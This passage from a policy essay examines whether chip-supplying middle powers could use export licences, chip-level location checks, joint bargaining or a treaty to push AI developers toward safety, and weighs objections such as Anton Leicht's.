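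Sjoerdsma was in Washington mainly to lobby against the MATCH Act, and the Dutch cabinet hoped that appearing to be a reliable partner would help persuade Congress that existing controls were enough. It therefore offered cooperation and did not make its signature conditional on the bill's withdrawal. The bill was still close to adoption more than five months later.

Taiwan has not signed the declaration, but it and the United States agreed in a joint statement on January 27, 2026, to "endorse the principles" and work closely with the signatories. The statement did not mention whether Taiwan would become one, as Focus Taiwan noted. Taiwan's Presidential Office called the result a step towards greater economic security at a time when industry was building "non-red" supply chains, which exclude China. Taiwan attended the June summit as a non-signatory, according to TechNews's *台出席矽盛世峰會* (2026).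 It takes part in much of the work but lacks the formal status given to countries that contribute far less to chip production.

Neither version of the declaration contains a safety condition. Both list "frontier foundation models" among the technologies on which signatories might cooperate, alongside logistics and energy, and both call "trustworthy systems" essential to security. But neither defines a trustworthy system or asks developers to test models, report incidents or hold back a dangerous release. The signatories of the separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* of June 2026 support "pro-innovation regulation" and a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test and deploy AI. An American official who opposed safety duties could quote this statement, but it does not rule them out. Japan's foreign ministry published it, and five months later Japan's government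 was planning binding duties for frontier developers.

Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and finds few tangible results so far. He still considers it the best available group for sustaining American technological leadership, which he describes as its purpose. He also argues that the United States cannot secure its supply chains alone and will have to offer partners clear benefits. That gives the partners something to bargain with. However, Bean describes Pax Silica as a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which Washington makes a separate agreement with each partner. This would suit Washington if it wanted to avoid negotiating with its suppliers as a group.

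One benefit the partners might have expected was reliable access to American AI. In both versions, the signatories promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. When Sjoerdsma signed on June 23, the US order suspending foreign access to Anthropic's newest models had been in force for eleven days. It applied to the Netherlands and to Japan and South Korea, which had signed six months earlier.

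## Proposals to use supply-chain power for AI safety, and the objections

No government appears to have refused to sell chips, materials or machines because a frontier developer's safety measures were too weak. Researchers and campaign groups have proposed ways to use the supply chain for AI safety, ranging from conditions on chip imports to a treaty under which middle powers would isolate any country that built dangerous systems. Critics think such plans would fail against the United States and that governments would do more good by preparing their own countries for AI.

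| Proposal | Who would have to act | What they would check |
|---|---|---|
| Supply only buyers that accept safety conditions | Governments that license chips and tools, including the US | Whether the buyer, or its country, meets the conditions |
| Build checks into chips | Chip designers, mostly American, and their manufacturers | Where chips are and what kind of work they do |
| Bargain jointly as suppliers | The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and partners | Whether Washington keeps its side of a deal |
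| Sign a treaty among middle powers | Countries with a fifth of the world's economy and population | Whether anyone is trying to build superintelligence |

### Conditional supply

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, accept inspections, and can obtain civilian nuclear technology in return. Belfield modelled the proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" on this treaty. Countries would need certified rules for frontier AI in order to import advanced chips. An International Artificial Intelligence Agency would be the counterpart of the nuclear inspectorate. Belfield sees the beginnings of such a system in the American chip controls of October 2022, which rely on cooperation from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

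Existing export controls would provide much of the machinery for a safety condition, but their purpose is to keep chips from China. A safety condition would also apply to the United States, which leaves most frontier AI law to states such as California. The agency would have to accept state law, or the United States would fail the test despite having the most frontier developers. Certifying a country's rules would also show little about how well it enforces them. South Korea, for example, would probably qualify even though its ministry has suspended most penalties until at least January 2027.

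A supplier country could instead attach a condition to a single licence. Suppose Seoul allowed SK hynix to ship memory to Nvidia only if the finished chips went to developers that let outsiders test their models before release. Nvidia would have to pass the condition on to its customers, who would have to pass it on to anyone who rented the chips. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity in a computing cluster owned by its competitor xAI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Korean officials would have to trace the memory chips through several companies to a developer that had bought nothing from South Korea.

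Governments can struggle to monitor even direct sales. The Dutch government licensed ASML's shipments to China in 2023 but was surprised by their extent, according to Dylan.

A safety condition that applied equally to American, Chinese and other buyers would fit the tradition of multilateral export control better than most current chip controls do. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and disarmament, points out that the multilateral regimes rest on shared security reasons and do not single out countries. It warns that controls aimed at particular states, or at purely strategic goals, could undermine the legitimacy of the whole system.

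### Checks inside chips

A chip can help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most this far away:

200 km × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

If the server is in Tokyo, the chip cannot be in Shanghai, which is more than 1,700 km away. The chip's owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. To cheat, the owner would have to extract the key and put it in a device near Tokyo, so the chip has to resist tampering.

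*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, calls for research on such checks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every area. MIRI also wants chips that can show whether they are training a model or running a finished one, and more advanced versions that would let authorities limit their use remotely.

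Usage checks could help South Korea apply its AI Basic Act, because officials now depend on developers to tell them which models have passed 10²⁶ operations. If chips kept a secure count of their operations, a group of 30,000 chips running together for three months would be easy to notice. But the count would not show whether the developer had tested the model, or whether the tests were any good.

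None of the four countries could introduce these checks alone, because American companies design most of the chips. MIRI's plan therefore begins with a working group inside the US government. Congress may require location checks sooner through the Chip Security Act, but their purpose would be to stop chips from reaching China. Taiwan and South Korea could end up making chips whose locations are reported to the US government, with no say over how American officials use the information.

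Chinese-made chips would escape the checks. SMIC is developing a 5-nanometre process that uses older lithography machines, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. The process would cost much more than TSMC's, but AEI thinks it would let Huawei make near-frontier AI chips at scale whatever sanctions other countries imposed. AEI wants tighter export controls, so it has reason to stress the danger. Still, even an expensive alternative would weaken any threat against Chinese developers, and a safety condition that affected only American developers would be much harder to defend in Washington.

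### Joint bargaining by suppliers

After the US suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, several writers urged the countries that supply the AI industry to negotiate together. *The Future's Not Set*, an essay by guywj, argues that a coalition could pool its members' chokepoints. It cites Judith Dada's list in the Economist, which combines Dutch lithography, South Korean memory and Japanese chip equipment with energy from Canada and Norway, industrial data from Germany, and British talent and security expertise. guywj concedes that ASML alone gave the Netherlands almost no influence, and that Washington might draw members away one by one, but argues that a failed coalition would cost far less than a failed attempt to build a frontier model. Governments could also reuse the coalition's institutions if they later decided to build such a model.

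This coalition would bargain for access to frontier models rather than for safety. AI Frontiers comes closer to a safety plan, suggesting that middle powers align how they evaluate models and monitor incidents while slowly building influence through shared purchasing standards and investment in one another's industries. The plan carries little risk because nobody would have to stop a shipment, but it also puts less pressure on developers.

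Forethought, a research organisation, goes much further and proposes that middle powers keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to frontier AI, and be willing to supply China instead if Washington refuses. If the United States seemed close to global dominance, the middle powers would demand a slowdown. They would also demand that any superintelligent system refuse to help crush other countries. Forethought admits that this safeguard would be very hard to verify, because inspectors would have to show that no combination of people and other AI systems could overcome the system's refusal.

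The threat to supply China is also hard to believe, because US export law could block many of the sales and Taiwan would have to offer its best chips to a government that claims its territory.

### A treaty without the superpowers

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have proposed a treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Middle powers could start it without the United States or China. Members would restrict AI hardware exports to countries outside a common inspection system and AI service imports from those countries. If a country crossed agreed limits, penalties would escalate from sanctions and embargoes to total economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to self-defence.

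The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. By rough arithmetic, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together have about 24% of GDP but only 8% of population. They would need India or several other populous countries, which have a much smaller role in chip production and might want different things from the treaty.

Miotti (2026), who founded ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Governments that believed this would have a reason to join whatever their neighbours did. Many governments do not believe it, or think that a rival will build the technology anyway.

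MIRI's proposed agreement has the same aim, but MIRI wants the United States and China to lead it. In reply to the objection that some countries would stay out, MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could detect and deter forbidden work elsewhere. That is plausible if the United States joins, but a coalition without it would be trying to restrain the country whose companies design most AI chips and own much of the world's cloud capacity.

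Middle powers could also try to mediate. An opinion article in The Korea Times in February 2026 urged South Korea and others to convene talks on slowing AI down, because nobody would suspect them of seeking dominance. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that advanced models are so hard to explain that governments will rely more on audits, certificates and disclosure. Countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India could gain influence by providing these. Mediation and auditing would not require threats, but the two superpowers would have to want these services.

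### Leicht's case against steering foreign developers

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank in Washington, rejects the aim behind most of these plans. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that middle powers cannot steer AI development in the United States and China, and that trying to do so makes things worse.

Leicht thinks rules for foreign companies work best when few people are paying attention, because officials can settle the details quietly and companies build systems to comply before politicians object. That may have worked for the EU's data protection law, but AI is now a matter of national strategy. A developer that dislikes an EU rule can ask the US government for help, and the EU has to consider American retaliation on other issues. Leicht expects the same resistance to international agreements, because he sees no way Washington would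 let other countries decide what American companies may build. He credits Conjecture and ControlAI with being honest about how much pressure their goal would require. But their treaty offers members no way to back down and gives each a large reward for leaving.

According to Leicht, these efforts also damage the cause of AI safety. American opponents of safety rules can present them as a foreign attempt to control the US economy. In middle powers, advocates lose credibility when they ask governments to use scarce bargaining power for benefits the whole world would share.

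He wants these advocates to work on the effects of AI use in their own countries. Criminals may target rich middle powers whose governments have been slow to prepare. Those governments cannot control the models, so they should fund defences against AI-assisted attacks. They also need a plan for jobs, because the US government can tax American AI companies and redistribute the money, while the South Korean or Dutch government may lose tax revenue as work moves to AI. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

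Leicht accepts that chip-producing countries have "real leverage", but he calls using it to halt AI development "economically suicidal". In *The Awareness Gap* he describes export controls on ASML's machines as a "desperation move" that countries might make after missing out on AI. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* he instead recommends trading a strong position in chips or manufacturing for computing power, access to models and military protection. He adds in *Import Imperatives* that countries could host data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access. The United States gains from such deals, whereas a safety condition would require it to give something up.

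The June order made Leicht doubt this strategy too. He wrote in *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) that no economic incentive truly binds the current US administration, so no ally can fully rely on American models. He estimated that a group of democracies could build its own frontier developer for about $500 billion over four years, using roughly 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips. He told Reed (2026) that this probably would not happen and that each six-month delay would add about $100 billion to the cost.

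His argument is strongest against treaties and embargoes. It is less certain for the EU AI Act, because the AI Office has since sent developers formal demands for information. He predicted that serious enforcement would not last once it became a burden, and the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic will test that prediction.

### Alignment, pooling and specialisation

In *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants*, a Carnegie study of South Korea, Draudt-Véjares and Lee (2026) describe another way to use a supply-chain position. They argue that Seoul has tied itself closely to the United States to become hard to replace, and can then bargain for security and technology. Samsung, for example, has signed a letter of intent to supply OpenAI with memory, and Nvidia has pledged 260,000 processors to South Korea by 2030. The study does not claim that South Korea can guide American decisions, and it warns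 that Seoul could be trapped if Washington withdrew from the region or became more demanding.

The June order supports the warning, since alignment did not protect Korean companies from it. Supporters of alignment could reply that agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic followed within days, and that open confrontation was unlikely to have restored access sooner.

*Middle power AI agency* (2026), from Brookings, another Washington think tank, recommends that middle powers pool their training runs, computing centres and testing, especially for AI in factories, hospitals and power grids. Governments would commit part of their purchasing to the resulting products. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, while the EU's planned AI gigafactories would get up to €10 billion of public money. Brookings acknowledges that the American industry needs equipment and memory from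 Europe, Japan and South Korea, but says that these supply positions "should not be treated as instruments of pressure". It thinks mutual dependence should make all sides more restrained.

The coalition could attach safety conditions to its pooled purchases, as Japan already does in its rules for government suppliers, and buyers need no export law to refuse a product. But the coalition would still be exposed to decisions made in Washington. Noetra, the Japanese industrial AI project that Brookings proposes as a starting point, plans to use about 27,500 processors from Nvidia, a US company.

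*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), from Oxford, is more optimistic about reaching the frontier. It estimates that European and other partners could combine enough computing power to build frontier models within a few years, though keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China. A successful project would bring a frontier developer under the members' own safety laws.

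Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out several strategies, including pooling and specialisation. It advises countries that specialise to concentrate on one or two fields, block foreign takeovers of strategic companies, and trade their special capabilities for long-term access to advanced models. Chatham House treats ASML as a Dutch "bargaining chip", which puts it closer than Brookings to the idea of using chips in negotiations, but like Leicht, it wants access to models in return.

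### Would the suppliers act together?

The United States organised the 2023 deal in which the Dutch and Japanese governments coordinated their export controls. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* attributes the deal's success partly to the US taking its allies' concerns seriously, including their wish for secrecy. A coalition formed to put conditions on the United States would not have the US to organise it.

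Leicht doubts that Japan, South Korea or the United Kingdom would reliably join even a project to build an allied model, because they need American security guarantees. Adding members may not help. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* points out that eastern EU countries want American troops to deter Russia, so they might yield to American pressure. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* predicts that Washington would respond to an independent bloc by making separate offers to its members.

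guywj's best answer is that pooled development would face the same problem at far greater cost. Brookings offers a partial remedy, which is to give members access to shared computing and contracts only while they keep contributing. In November, several EU governments backed the Dutch against the MATCH Act, but objecting together is much easier than losing sales together.

### Would Washington retaliate or tolerate conditions?

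Brookings expects the United States to react even to the cooperative plan that Brookings proposes. Washington could put conditions on chip licences and cloud contracts, discourage partners through its security relationships, or impose tariffs on semiconductors. Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter telling partners that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The letter's immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but its wording could also cover a coalition of allies. It is unclear whether the department ever sent it.

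Supporters of joint bargaining answer that the United States needs these countries to compete with China. Forethought relies heavily on this argument, and AI Frontiers doubts that Washington can keep restricting models while depending on its allies' components and revenue. Both arguments support demands for access to models better than demands for safety conditions, because American companies earn money by selling models abroad. Washington would be most likely to tolerate a safety condition that repeats what Californian law already requires, but such a condition would also change the least.

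### Can anyone check a safety demand?

A supplier can easily check whether a developer has published a safety framework or given testers a model before release. Checking a promise to slow down is harder, since the developer could move work to other data centres or improve a model without a large training run. Chip checks would help detect work moved to other data centres, but would help much less in detecting improvements made without a large training run.

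Leicht's objection to the easily checked demands is that the transparency Europe gained through its Code of Practice may not go far enough beyond California's law to justify the effort. A supplier could instead ask for independent testing before release, which is easy to confirm and could uncover dangers the developer missed. But testing protects the public only if somebody can delay the release when the results are bad, and Washington would resist giving a foreign institute that power.

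### Would voters accept the cost?

Export controls have already cost the Netherlands billions of dollars in sales to China, according to Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future*. The government accepted the loss assuming that the United States would remain a reliable partner. A dispute with Washington would be much more expensive and would undermine that assumption. The damage would also spread well beyond ASML, which spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. One of Dylan's interviewees said that using ASML as a weapon would require a tolerance for risk that the Dutch had not shown.

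Supporters of a harder line can point to the anger in June, when politicians as different as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands called for AI sovereignty. But voters who want reliable access to American models may not be willing to lose jobs to make those models safer. Treaty advocates would say job losses are worth accepting if the alternative is human extinction. That argument can only persuade voters who believe the danger is real, which is one reason these groups put so much effort into public campaigns.

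### What would change minds

The easiest test would be a single licence. If the Dutch or South Korean government added a modest safety condition, such as requiring incident reports from the final user, and Washington accepted it, Leicht's claim that outsiders cannot influence development would look much weaker. If Washington threatened tariffs and the government withdrew the condition within weeks, supporters of conditional supply would have to explain why a larger demand would be more likely to succeed. Similarly, if members of a coalition accepted separate American offers, the case for joint bargaining would look much weaker.

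Another suspension of foreign access would put more pressure on the advocates of alignment, especially if it lasted for months and affected every important supplier. Leicht has said that one or two more episodes like June's could change which countries would join an allied project. A written guarantee of access for South Korea, honoured during the next American security scare, would be good evidence that alignment works.

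A serious AI incident in one of these countries might not settle the argument. If an American model helped attackers shut down hospitals in Osaka, voters might accept sacrifices they would reject today, and Leicht himself thinks desperate governments could turn to their chip leverage. But he could also cite the attack as proof that Japan should have spent more on defending its hospitals. The Japanese government's response would be more informative than the attack, particularly if it demanded a change to the model and the developer had to decide whether to comply.
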